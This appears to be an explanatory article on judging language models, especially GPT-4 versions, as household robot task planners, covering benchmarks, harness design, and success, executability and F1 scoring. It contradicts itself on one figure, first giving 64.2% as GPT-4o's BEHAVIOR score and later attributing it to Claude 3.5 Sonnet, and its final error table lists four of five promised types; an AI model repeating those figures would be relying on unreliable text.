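# Is GPT-4 a strong planner for physical tasks? How language models are compared on following instructions in the physical world

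## What it means to call GPT-4 a strong planner

Robot task planning is the problem of turning an instruction, such as "clear the table", into an ordered list of actions that a robot can carry out. Engineers long handled it with search programs that need a formal description of every object and action. In 2022 researchers began trying large language models instead, because these models learn a good deal about household tasks from the human writing they are trained on. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people soon described it as a strong planner for physical tasks. That description is hard to judge because "strong" can mean at least three things and "GPT-4" at least four.

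### One instruction, three parts

A robot system that follows instructions usually has three parts. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene. The task planner turns the instruction and that description into a sequence of skills, which are ready-made actions it can call by name, such as "open the fridge". The controller turns each skill into movements of joints, wheels or grippers. Together, these parts form an embodied agent, a program that acts through a real or simulated body and receives the effects of its actions as new input.

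*LoTa-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language models as household planners, includes the instruction "Put a chilled apple in the microwave". The robot's perception system has to determine that there is an apple on the counter, that the fridge and microwave are shut, and where the robot is. The apple on the counter is not chilled, so the planner has to add steps for chilling it, which the instruction leaves out. A workable plan has thirteen skills: go to the apple, pick it up, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in, close it, and (after a wait, in a real kitchen) open it, take the apple out, close it, go to the microwave, open it, put the apple in, close it. A one-armed robot needs a different order, since it cannot open the fridge with the apple in its gripper. The controller has to work out a path for the arm at each "pick up" and close the gripper firmly enough to hold the apple without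 crushing it.

A robot told to put an apple in the microwave may fail because its perception system mistakes a tomato for the apple, its planner omits the step of opening the microwave, or its gripper slips. In each case the apple doesn't get there, so a score for the whole system doesn't show which part failed. Scoring the planner alone avoids this problem but doesn't show what the robot would have done.

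A plan is grounded if its objects exist in the scene and the robot can carry out its steps there in the given order. It is executable if the robot can carry out every step, even if the plan doesn't achieve the goal. To measure success, a program checks goal conditions, which are statements about the final state such as "the apple is in the microwave" and "the apple is cold". The task success rate is the share of tasks in which every goal condition holds at the end. An open-loop planner writes the whole plan in advance, while a closed-loop planner chooses further steps after seeing the results of earlier ones, so it can react if the fridge door sticks. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the observations, the available actions, any feedback, and often an in-context example, which is a solved task placed in the prompt for the model to imitate.

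### Three simulated households

Most comparisons take place in simulated homes, because real robots are slow and household objects can break. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) provides 25,743 English directives for 8,055 demonstrations of seven types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, in 120 rooms. The rooms come from AI2-THOR (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017), a simulator with near photo-realistic interiors and objects that an agent can act on.

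For *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) collected 2,821 programs from crowd workers. Each program describes a household activity as a list of simple steps, such as walking to the television and switching it on. Their simulator animates a character performing such programs in furnished homes, using complete information about the scene and ready-made animations for the steps.

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) takes 100 activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. It gives each activity goal conditions in a logical language that a program can check against the simulated physics. Its successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 1,000 activities in 50 scenes. Most of the activities were chosen by asking 1,461 people what they would like robots to do.

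ALFRED, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR differ in how much of the robot's control they leave out. Srivastava and colleagues class ALFRED and VirtualHome as tests of task planning only, and BEHAVIOR as a test of planning and control together. They estimate that a near-optimal run takes fewer than 100 steps in ALFRED or VirtualHome and between 300 and 20,000 in BEHAVIOR. In VirtualHome the simulator locates the apple and moves the hand, so even a perfect score there reflects only planning. What a benchmark tests also depends on how it is run. Li and colleagues ran their own baselines on BEHAVIOR-1K both with direct control of the robot's movements and with ready-made action primitives, which remove much of the control problem.

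### Language models as planners before GPT-4

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested whether language models could write usable household plans without extra training. They gave each model one solved example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and let it write the steps. Ten human judges then decided whether the steps would complete the task, for 88 tasks from VirtualHome, a household simulator. The judges accepted 77.86% of the plans by the largest GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4, and 70.05% of human-written plans, but the simulator could execute only 7.79% of the GPT-3 plans.

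The comparison with people favors GPT-3, because the people had to assemble their plans from a fixed vocabulary in a graphical interface, while GPT-3 wrote free text. The gap could also easily be noise, since each figure has a standard error of five to six points. The low executability is the firmer finding. Some steps failed because they used words that had no equivalent in the simulator ("microwave the chocolate milk") and others because they were ambiguous ("open TV"). Some plans also left out what a person would do without thinking, such as opening the fridge before reaching for the milk.

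Huang and colleagues then corrected the plans as the model wrote them. A second language model replaced each step with the closest in meaning of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows, and the planner received the replacement before writing the next step. They also used the solved task most similar to the new one as the in-context example. Executability rose to 73.05% for GPT-3, but the judges' approval fell to 66.13%, partly because some compound steps have no single equivalent in VirtualHome and partly because some plans ended too early. The study deliberately assumed a controller that could carry out steps such as "grab cup" and gave the model no view of the home, so GPT-3 was in effect planning for a generic kitchen.

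*On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses that second omission with a test called G-PlanET. In one example, a teapot has to be moved from the stove to a shelf. The correct plan for one particular kitchen begins with turning right and walking to the stove, and a model can't work out that direction from general knowledge about teapots. Lin, Huang and colleagues converted the ALFRED data so that the model receives the goal and a table of the objects in the room, about 74 on average, with each object's type, position, rotation and the surface or container that holds it.

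Lin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on BART, a fairly small language model that they trained on this data. They scored each plan by comparing the key actions in its steps with a reference plan, with 1 as a full match. In rooms whose layout was new to the model, the larger BART scored 0.41 from the goal alone, 0.44 with the table describing the scene, and 0.65 with the table when it also wrote the plan one step at a time, with its earlier steps as input. So the table alone helped this model little. These scores measure resemblance to the reference, and a plan can resemble it and still fail. Lin and colleagues also tried to measure success by passing the plans to an existing ALFRED agent, but the agent did about equally well whichever step-by-step instructions it got, including the reference ones. They did not test a chat model. The question of whether a model like GPT-4 can plan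 for the actual room, and the difficulty of scoring its plans, therefore predate GPT-4's release.

### Four models under one name

OpenAI launched GPT-4 with text input for customers and kept image input as a research preview, according to its announcement, *GPT-4*. Users got image input with GPT-4V, which OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) system card* (2023) covers. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o the following spring, in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). GPT-4V and GPT-4o are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input.

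| Name | Announced | Input | Of interest to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Text (images in a closed preview) | Prompt and answer share 8,192 tokens, or word fragments; limited access to a 32,768-token version |
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Text and images | Can work from a picture of the scene |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | Text; images through a separate vision version | 128,000 tokens; knowledge up to April 2023 |
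| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Text, audio, images and video | On a par with GPT-4 Turbo in English text and code |

The differences between GPT-4 versions affect planning. A list of all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows would not fit in the first GPT-4's 8,192 tokens, so a harness for that version has to select or compress what it shows the model. A result on camera images cannot come from the text-only GPT-4 that the public could use in spring 2023. Readers need to know the version or date behind any score reported for "GPT-4".

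It is now mostly impossible to rerun the old tests because OpenAI is retiring the models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the first dated version, gpt-4-0314, on 26 March 2026, and will shut down the June 2023 version, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o on 23 October 2026. The last GPT-4o versions in its standard service will close on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model in their place.

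Other models had passed GPT-4 well before that. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) compared 18 language models on four planning abilities, including interpreting a goal and putting actions in order. On the BEHAVIOR tasks, o1-preview, an OpenAI model from autumn 2024, scored highest at 74.9%, compared with 64.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI has since moved through the GPT-5 series to GPT-6. Any claim about GPT-4's rank as a planner therefore applies only to 2023 and part of 2024.

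### Three readings of "strong"

In the comparative sense, a strong planner is one that beats other models of its time. To support this claim, a researcher needs to test GPT-4 and rival models on the same tasks with the same harness. GPT-4 could complete few of the tasks and still count as strong, but the claim no longer holds once a better model appears.

On the success reading, a strong planner completes most of the tasks it gets, regardless of how other models perform. Whether a model qualifies depends on the tasks, because completing most of a set of one-step errands is a different achievement from completing most of the BEHAVIOR activities. It also depends on what information the harness provides. A model that receives a complete list of objects and their locations has an easier job than one that must open drawers to find the fork.

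The autonomy reading is the most demanding. It means the model is good enough to run a robot using the robot's own sensors and a real controller, with nobody standing by to correct it. Only trials on robots can establish that. The kind of failure matters as well as the number, since a fork in a running microwave is a fire risk, while an apple left on the counter is a nuisance.

A model can be the strongest planner in a comparison and still fail most of its tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory gives three models the same 100 kitchen tasks in a simulator where every skill works perfectly. Model A completes 38, model B 24 and model C 19, so model A is the strongest planner of the three even though it fails 62 tasks. The laboratory then runs model A on a real robot, whose controller carries out each skill correctly 95 times in 100. If every successful plan has ten skills,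 errors are independent, and the robot cannot recover from one, it will complete a correct plan with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. It would therefore complete about 23 of the 38 tasks that succeeded in simulation. Model A is still the best planner tested, but the robot would fail about 77 of the 100 tasks, too many for anyone to leave it alone in a kitchen.

Early enthusiasm for GPT-4 seldom distinguished these meanings. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), a collection of early experiments with GPT-4V, cast the model as a home robot, showed it photographs from a property site's virtual house tour, and asked it to "go to the kitchen and retrieve an item from the fridge". After each action it proposed, the researchers showed it the next view. One tour of one house can show that such behaviour is possible, but it cannot establish a success rate, and the test used no actual robot.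 *Large Language Models for Robotics* (2024) reported that GPT-4V improves robot performance, based on just over 40 cases from nine datasets. A success rate of 50% measured on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. GPT-4V also received a video demonstration with each instruction, which is more help than a robot gets in an unfamiliar home.

At launch, OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-4 than many of its readers were. It described the model as "not fully reliable" and advised great care where the stakes are high, up to avoiding the model altogether. That is hard to reconcile with calling GPT-4 a strong planner in the sense that it can plan on its own. The first measured scores on household tasks do not settle even whether it plans better than other models. In *LoTa-Bench*, GPT-4 completed 40.38% of the ALFRED tasks, more than GPT-3, and 34.17% of a second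 set, fewer than GPT-3, but the two models were tested in different set-ups.

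## Choosing what the model is given and what it must return

Anyone comparing planners must first decide what information the models receive and in what form they must answer. Both choices change the task. Picking "open the fridge" from a menu is much easier than steering a gripper to the fridge handle, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these the model did. Researchers have used four main forms of output, and a plan for "put a chilled apple in the microwave" looks quite different in each.

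### Picking a skill from a list

The most restrictive form is a menu. The harness holds a list of skills, such as "find an apple" and "open the fridge", and the model only has to indicate which one comes next. It doesn't even have to write the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or word piece, so the harness can calculate how probable each skill name is as a continuation of the prompt. For a skill whose name consists of the word pieces w₁ to wₙ, *LoTa-Bench* defines the score as the product of their probabilities:

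P(skill | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The prompt holds the instruction, some solved tasks and the skills chosen so far. Suppose the model gives "pick", "up", "the" and "apple" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The skill "pick up the apple" then scores their product, 0.18. The harness adds the skill with the highest score to the prompt and repeats this until "done" scores highest or the plan reaches a maximum length. Since no probability exceeds 1, an extra word piece can never raise a skill's score, so how the skills are worded affects which ones are chosen.

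Scoring every skill at every step is slow. LoTa-Bench instead lets the model write the skill name one token at a time and steers it away from tokens that don't fit a name on the list of skills. With one small model, a full test took 87 minutes this way, compared with 1,649 minutes when scoring every skill, and the model did slightly better with the faster method. Both methods need more control over the output than OpenAI's chat interface allowed, so GPT-4 was given the list in its prompt and had to write out a whole plan.

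The product of probabilities shows whether a skill is a sensible next line of text, but it contains nothing about the state of the kitchen. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, supplied the missing part with a method called SayCan. For each skill, their robot has a learned function that takes the current camera image and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed right now. They trained these functions by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, so the expected reward is the chance of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

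score(skill) = P(skill name | instruction, earlier skills) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

Multiplying a skill's language score by its chance of success assumes that a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability the language model gives it, and that a skill that fails doesn't advance it at all. Suppose the robot is across the kitchen from the apple. "Pick up the apple" has a language score of 0.18 but only a 0.05 chance of working from there, so its product is 0.009. "Go to the counter" has a language score of 0.08 and a 0.9 chance of working, so its product is 0.072. The robot therefore goes to the counter first.

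Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a large Google language model. Human raters accepted 84% of its plans in a mock kitchen, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions there. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, raters accepted only 67% of the plans in the mock kitchen. The estimates mattered most for 11 instructions that began from a partly finished state. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly, compared with 2 using the language score alone. One weakness is that SayCan adds each chosen skill to the prompt even if the robot fails to carry it out, so a failure can affect later planning only by changing the success estimates. The method also needs a success estimate for every skill, which takes a great deal of robot training.

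### Writing steps in plain language

A model can also write its steps in ordinary English and leave the harness to turn each one into a skill. For the apple, it might write "cool the apple in the refrigerator". A robot needs several skills to do that, so no single skill matches, but the harness must still handle the step.

The matching method of Huang and colleagues, which sharply raised GPT-3's executability in 2022, turns the step the model wrote and every allowed step into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It scores each allowed step by the angle between its list and the written step's (the cosine similarity), with a bonus for phrases to which the planner gave a higher probability. The method picks the allowed step with the highest score, or ends the plan if that score falls below a threshold. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had the same trade-off as GPT-3, with executability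 rising from 18% to 79% and the judges' approval falling from 65% to 55%.

*Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) lists mistakes made by a similar matching method, which turned "close the fridge" into switching the fridge off and "wait for the toast to be ready" into drinking the toaster. The paper instead uses a second language model for the translation, which is given examples of correct translations and returns a "pass" marker when no skill fits. This avoids such errors, but the score then depends on both models, so a comparison of planners has to use the same translator for all of them.

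SayCan also tested letting PaLM write its steps freely, with the harness mapping each step to the nearest skill. Raters accepted 74% of these plans, compared with 84% when using SayCan's combined score.

### Writing a program

In the third form the model returns code, which the robot's computer runs. A program for the apple might look like this, with invented functions:

```
open_door("fridge")
put_inside("apple", "fridge")
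close_door("fridge")
while temperature("apple") > 8:
    wait(60)
open_door("microwave")
open_door("fridge")
put_inside("apple", "microwave")
close_door("fridge")
close_door("microwave")
```

The loop checks a sensor until the apple is cold, whereas a fixed menu could at most offer a "wait" skill of some preset length. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach with another version of Codex. The prompt names the available functions, such as one that returns an object's position and one that puts an object on another, and gives examples of instructions followed by their code. The model may call functions that don't exist yet. The harness finds them and asks the model to write them, repeating until none are missing. Before running a program, the harness checks that it contains no import statements or other commands that could reach outside the functions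 provided.

Code helps most where a task involves quantities. A planner that chooses from a menu of skills can carry out "Move the coke can a bit to the right" only if the menu includes that skill, but a program can read the can's position and add ten centimeters. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with ten colored blocks and ten bowls. On multi-step tasks whose instructions and objects did not appear in the prompt, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote English steps. On new geometric tasks, such as placing the blocks in a diagonal line, the programs succeeded in 62% of trials, and the English planner could not attempt them.

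A program can only use what its functions report and control. Codex also had trouble with commands much more complex than its examples, such as "build a house with the blocks". *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, covers later systems that turn the programs into structured controllers or monitor them as they run. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), another survey, the central bottleneck for robots is that code works in discrete symbols while their movements are continuous, uncertain and subject to contact and safety limits.

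### Choosing small movements

In the fourth form, low-level control, the model chooses the movements itself. To pick up the apple, it would have to return numbers that mean something like "move the gripper to 10 centimeters above the apple, go down 8 centimeters, close". It would then have to work out how to pull open a fridge door without letting go of the handle.

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 35 science experiments in a simulated laboratory, such as measuring the concentration of an acid with a robot arm. The same tasks can be run at several levels of control. At the most basic level, the agent receives camera images and the state of the robot, and can only set target positions for the arm's joints and send commands to the gripper. The next level adds a tool that outlines named objects in the images, exact distances to them, and software that moves the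 arm without collisions. The highest level adds ready-made skills for grasping, carrying, placing and pressing. The forms of output can overlap because the agent acts by writing code at every level, and a program can call skills or move joints.

At the levels without ready-made skills, the agent has to work out how to make contact with each object, which a household benchmark with a "pick up" skill doesn't test. Having ready-made skills makes a large difference even for the models of 2026. On five of the experiments, three agents succeeded at most 20% of the time on their own and at least 70% of the time when the system carried out every operation for them.

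### What help the harness can give

How much the model has to do depends on how much of the answer the output format requires it to produce and how much of the situation the harness leaves it to work out. Harnesses commonly provide six kinds of help, each of which removes a different part of the problem.

| Help | In the apple task | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objects present | "apple, tomato, fridge, microwave" | Recognize objects and find out what the system calls them |
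| Object locations | "apple: on the counter" | Search the kitchen, including closed cupboards |
| Valid actions | A list that includes "open the fridge" | Phrase steps in the robot's vocabulary |
| In-context examples | A solved task with a chilled bowl | Work out the answer format, and sometimes the procedure |
| Error messages | "The microwave is closed" | Notice a failure and find its cause |
| Chance to replan | A new plan after a failed step | Get the whole plan right the first time |

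A list of valid actions can give the model information beyond the vocabulary it may use. If the list contains only the actions that are possible at that moment, the model no longer has to check that the microwave is open before it puts something in. If the harness builds the list from the objects in the room, the list also reveals what the room contains. LoTa-Bench's list for ALFRED consisted of the 214 skills that occur in the reference solutions of the training tasks, so it left out actions that none of those solutions used.

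A robot can have an object's location when the language model doesn't. LoTa-Bench assumes that the robot has the location of every object, and its "find an apple" skill goes straight to one. But the model's prompt leaves out whether an object is behind a door. Of GPT-3's 162 failures on ALFRED, 21 were of this kind, such as trying to grab something inside a closed drawer.

In-context examples can be very similar to the test tasks. One of LoTa-Bench's ALFRED prompts has 18 solved tasks, including "Put the chilled bowl in the microwave". A model that receives it can solve the apple task by replacing the bowl with an apple and leaving out the cupboard that held the bowl, without having to work out that "chilled" implies a trip to the fridge. Examples can also mislead. In the same prompt, the solution to "Put a spoon in the sink" gives steps for a ladle. One LLaMA 2 model completed between 9.6%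 and 17.8% of the ALFRED tasks depending on which 12 random examples it received. On LoTa-Bench's other task set, a LLaMA model with examples similar to each task achieved 43% of the subgoals, while the much larger GPT-3 achieved 41% with random examples.

Error messages often contain information that a real robot would have to discover. In one LoTa-Bench experiment, when "pick up" fails because the object is out of sight inside a container, the message gives that reason and names the container. Bhat and colleagues also passed the simulator's error messages to GPT-4, and its success rate on VirtualHome tasks rose from 38% to 54%. They had only ten test tasks, though, so the gain is between one and two tasks.

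Letting a model replan helps it even without a message, because it can learn about the kitchen from failed attempts. Huang and colleagues therefore allowed only one plan per task, arguing that repeated attempts amount to extracting information the planner isn't supposed to have. A robot in a real home can try a second drawer, so replanning is realistic up to a point. It becomes unrealistic when a failed attempt has no consequences, as in a simulator where a dropped glass doesn't break.

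### LLM-Planner: replanning from observations

With *LLM-Planner*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to give the model less advance knowledge and let it revise its plan instead. They objected that SayCan needs a complete list of possible skills beforehand, which is hard to compile for an unfamiliar home and grows quickly with the number of objects. In LLM-Planner, GPT-3 writes a plan as pairs of an action and an object, such as "PickupObject potato", where the action is either navigation or one of seven kinds of interaction. An existing ALFRED system called HLSM supplies the object detector and the controller.

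The prompt explains the task, lists the allowed actions and gives nine solved examples. The harness selects these from a pool of 100 by finding the instructions most similar to the new one, so the prompt for "cook a potato" would include "cook an egg" rather than "clean a plate". The prompt then gives the new instruction, the steps already completed and the objects the detector has recognized so far.

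The robot gets a new plan when an action fails or when it has spent too many steps on its current subgoal. In Song and colleagues' example, the robot is told to cook a potato and put it into the recycle bin. The first plan sends it to a potato. It can't find one, but it has passed a fridge. GPT-3 receives "fridge" in the list of objects and writes a new plan that starts with opening the fridge. Later there is no recycle bin, but the list now contains a garbage can, so GPT-3 changes the plan again. With no explanation of what went wrong, GPT-3 has to infer from the list that potatoes may be in the fridge and that the garbage can is probably what the person meant.

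The 100 examples are less than 0.5% of ALFRED's 21,023 training examples. In test homes that were new to the system, LLM-Planner completed 13.4% of tasks from the goal alone and 16.4% when it also received step-by-step instructions written by people. When HLSM's planner learned from the same 100 examples, HLSM completed 0.6%, and another system, FILM, completed 0.2%. With the full training data, HLSM reached 20.3% from the goal alone, and FILM reached 27.8% with step-by-step instructions. LLM-Planner was far better than both with little data, about level with some older systems trained on the full data, and clearly behind the best. The count of 100 includes only examples that pair an instruction with a plan, and HLSM's detector and navigation had also learned from a large amount of simulated data.

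Replanning added only 1.8 percentage points when the system was given the goal alone and 0.6 when it also had step-by-step instructions, largely because the controller limited performance. In the validation homes, the full system completed 15.4% of tasks. A perfect controller raised that to 47.3%, while a perfect planner with the ordinary controller would have reached only 24.3%. Song and colleagues also ran SayCan in these homes and told it about every object in advance. It completed 9.9% of tasks and called the language model 22 times per task, compared with 7 for LLM-Planner. The gap in success may not be exact because they used their own version of SayCan, but the extra calls arise because SayCan scores a list of possible actions at every step.

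### Rich and minimal harnesses

A rich harness supplies most of the help in the table and carries out the skills itself. The main reason to use one is to isolate planning. A weak controller hides differences between planners because the robot fails whichever plan it gets. In LLM-Planner, replanning improved success in the validation homes by 1.1 points with HLSM's controller and by 4.6 points with a perfect controller. A rich harness also suits someone who already has a robot with a detector and a set of skills and wants to choose a model to do the planning.

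The argument for a minimal harness is that it credits the model only with what the model did. If the prompt contains a nearly identical solved task and the simulator explains every mistake, part of the score is due to the people who wrote the harness. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimal approach with ten recent models and 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and one new one. Its harness records the interaction, returns the results of each action and leaves every decision to the model. It adds no perception or control tools, but it keeps whatever each original benchmark provides, including any ready-made skills, so the amount of help still varies from task to task.

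A harness may also favor some models over others. In LoTa-Bench's replanning experiment, two sizes of LLaMA 2 scored almost the same without feedback, at 21.2% for the smaller and 21.6% for the larger. With error messages and a chance to replan, the smaller fell to 17.8% and the larger rose to 24.0%. On 208 tasks this could still be chance, but the pattern is plausible because a model can gain from feedback only if it is able to use it. Anyone with the budget should therefore run the models both with and without feedback. If the order of the models changes, the result applies to the combination of model and harness and is weak evidence about the model alone.

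### What a report must disclose

Readers can interpret a planning score only if the report gives them the following:

- The exact model version, the dates of the tests, the sampling settings and the number of runs per task.
- The form of output, and what the harness does with an answer that matches no skill: reject it, replace it with the nearest one, or skip it.
- The complete prompt, with the number of in-context examples, how the researchers chose them, and whether any solves the same type of task as the test.
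- What the model learns about the scene (objects, locations, whether doors are open), and whether this comes from the simulator's records or from a detector that can be wrong.
- The list of valid actions, and whether it contains all skills or only those possible at that moment.
- The wording of error messages, what triggers a new plan, and how many new plans the model may make.
- What carries out the skills, and how often each one succeeds when the planner calls it correctly.
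- The limits on steps, tokens and time, and what ends a run. Huang, Zhao and colleagues check the final state separately, so a model can't pass by declaring that it has finished.
- How crashes and interrupted connections count. In the same study they count as failures.
- Which tasks the researchers used to tune the prompt and settings. Song and colleagues used only their 100 training examples for this, which kept the test tasks out of the design.
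- Every difference in these points between one model and another.

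## Scoring a plan

Two laboratories can run the same model in the same harness and publish different results because they score its plans differently. One may report the percentage of steps that a simulator can carry out, and the other the percentage of tasks that end with the instructed result. A plan can do well on the first measure and fail the second, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

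### Goal conditions and the success formula

Whoever designs a benchmark writes a list of goal conditions for each task. For "put a chilled apple in the microwave", the list might be that the apple is cold, the apple is in the microwave, and the microwave is shut. When the plan ends, a program compares the list with the final state:

success = 1 if every goal condition holds in the final state, otherwise 0

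task success rate = sum of the successes ÷ number of tasks

Shridhar and colleagues scored ALFRED this way in 2019, and *PAIR* (2026), a recent benchmark for robots in smart homes, still uses the rule.

The formula doesn't depend on how the robot reached the final state, because most tasks can be done in several good ways. Tasks can also have several correct final states. If the goal is one apple in each of two jars, either apple can go in either jar. According to *Embodied Agent Interface*, the BEHAVIOR tasks allow 4,164 such combinations on average, so a checker that accepted only one would reject many correct plans.

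The list of conditions has to be written carefully. ALFRED has four for "Put a hot potato slice on the counter": a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. Without the fourth, a robot could pass by heating one slice and leaving a different one on the counter.

Some tasks, such as petting a cat, leave no trace in the final state, so *Embodied Agent Interface* adds required actions to their goals. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, scores 21 tasks by the final state and the other four by whether a required event happened along the way.

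Even a competent agent may not complete every task. Shridhar and colleagues had five people attempt 100 ALFRED tasks with a keyboard and mouse, and the participants completed 91% of them. A model's success rate on those tasks is easier to interpret next to that figure.

### Executability and partial credit

Task success is strict, so researchers often report two more lenient measures with it:

executability = steps carried out ÷ steps in the plan

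partial credit = goal conditions that hold at the end ÷ all goal conditions

Here is an invented plan for the apple, for a two-armed robot: go to the apple, pick it up, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in, close it, open it, take the apple out, close it, go to the microwave, put the apple in, close it. The plan leaves out opening the microwave. The robot completes the first ten steps, but the last two fail because the microwave door is already shut. The robot ends up holding the cold apple.

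| Plan | Steps carried out | Goal conditions met | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets to open the microwave | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 |
| Skips the fridge and goes straight to the microwave | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 |
| Complete plan | 13 of 13 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 |

Every step of the plan that skips the fridge runs, but the apple it delivers is warm. This plan gets the same executability score as the complete plan and the same partial credit as the plan that got stuck.

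Papers use "executability" in two senses. Bhat and colleagues count steps, as in the table, so the first plan would score 83%. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of language models on VirtualHome, counts whole plans that run to the end without a failure and calls this the "execution success rate". The first plan scores 0 on that measure.

Partial credit depends on which conditions count. The microwave in the example was shut before the robot moved, so even an empty plan would meet one of the three conditions. *ProgPrompt* (2022), a method in which GPT-3 writes household plans as programs, avoids this by counting only the conditions that change during a correct demonstration. The shut microwave then doesn't count, so the two faulty plans score one half and the empty plan scores 0.

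A plan's score also depends on what the simulator does after a failed step. If the model leaves out the first "open the fridge" step, a simulator that stops at the failed step leaves the robot holding a warm apple, with one of three conditions met. If the simulator skips the failed step and continues, the robot eventually puts the warm apple in the microwave and shuts the door, which meets two.

ALFRED gives partial credit only for conditions that hold at the end, while *PAIR* counts a subtask as complete if its condition was met at any time. If the subtask is to put an apple in the microwave, a robot that puts it in and then takes it out again gets credit under PAIR's rule but not under ALFRED's.

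A low partial score is weak evidence that a model understood the instruction. Shridhar and colleagues tested a version of their baseline agent that never received the instruction. In unfamiliar rooms it met 6.6% of goal conditions, compared with 7.3% for the best version that did receive it. Partial credit shows how far failed plans got, but it doesn't measure success. One variant in ProgPrompt's experiments earned reasonable partial credit but never completed a task.

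Neither measure penalizes extra actions, so Shridhar and colleagues also multiply each score by the ratio of actions in the expert's demonstration to actions the agent took, capped at 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the expert gets half the credit. This weighting lowers the human score from 91.0% to 85.8%.

Some researchers score a plan by how closely it resembles a reference plan. When Puig and colleagues trained a model on VirtualHome with a reward for resemblance, its programs became more like the reference programs, but a smaller share of them could run. Adding a reward for running in the simulator raised that share again.

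### Four abilities, scored one by one

If a model's plan fails to get an apple into the microwave, its success rate falls, but the rate doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the goal or put the steps in the wrong order. *Embodied Agent Interface* therefore splits planning into four abilities. It tests the model on one at a time and uses correct data or conventional software for the rest.

| Ability | Input | Output | Metric |
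|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Instruction and initial state | Goal conditions in a formal language | F1 score against the correct conditions |
| Subgoal decomposition | Initial state and goal | Intermediate states in order, such as "apple in fridge, then apple in microwave" | Whether actions that produce these states run, and whether they reach the goal |
| Action sequencing | Initial state, goal and available actions | List of actions | Whether the actions run, and whether they reach the goal |
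| Transition modeling | Names of actions, with the task | What each action requires and what it changes | F1 score against definitions by human experts, and whether a conventional planner can find a plan with the model's definitions |

The F1 score measures the overlap between two lists. For example, a model might turn the apple instruction into four conditions: the apple is cold, the apple is in the microwave, the fridge is open, and the apple is in the fridge. The correct list has three: the apple is cold, the apple is in the microwave, and the microwave is shut. Two conditions are on both lists.

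precision = 2 correct ÷ 4 predicted = 0.50

recall = 2 correct ÷ 3 true = 0.67

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

Precision falls when the model adds false conditions, and recall falls when it leaves out true ones. F1 is high only if both are high. It weights all conditions equally, so a model loses as much for leaving out that the apple should be cold as for leaving out that the microwave should be shut.

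Models often mistake steps toward the goal for parts of the goal, as with the two false conditions in the example. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, models listed an open freezer as part of the goal of drinking water. They also left out conditions that people leave unsaid. For serving a meal, every model listed chicken on the table as the goal, because that is how people talk. The correct goal was chicken on a plate and the plate on the table.

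Scoring subgoal decomposition takes an extra step, since a simulator can't run a list of states. A search program looks for short sequences of actions that lead from each state to the next. If it finds several, the model gets the score of the best one, which makes the metric somewhat generous.

Transition modeling has two metrics, F1 and planning success rate, which can rank models differently. For the action "put in the microwave", a correct definition requires that the robot is holding the object and that the door is open. A model that omits the door condition loses some F1, but the conventional planner may then find a plan more easily because it has one fewer requirement to meet. A real robot following that plan would fail if the door were closed. On VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a lower F1 than GPT-4o (34.1% against 46.7%) but a much higher planning success rate (91.9% against 68.2%).

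The benchmark's overall score is the average of a model's scores on the four abilities, where the transition modeling score is the mean of its two metrics. GPT-4o's overall score on BEHAVIOR was 59.8%. The 64.2% given for GPT-4o earlier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Because the average combines overlap between lists with success in a simulator, 59.8% is not the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed.

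### Naming the errors

When a plan fails to run, *Embodied Agent Interface* labels the failure automatically. Five types matter most for planning:

| Error | In the apple task |
|---|---|
| Invented object (or action) | "Put the apple in the blast chiller", in a kitchen without one |
| Impossible action | "Open the apple" |
| Extra step | "Close the microwave" when it is already shut |
| Missing step | "Put the apple in the microwave" when the plan has never opened it |
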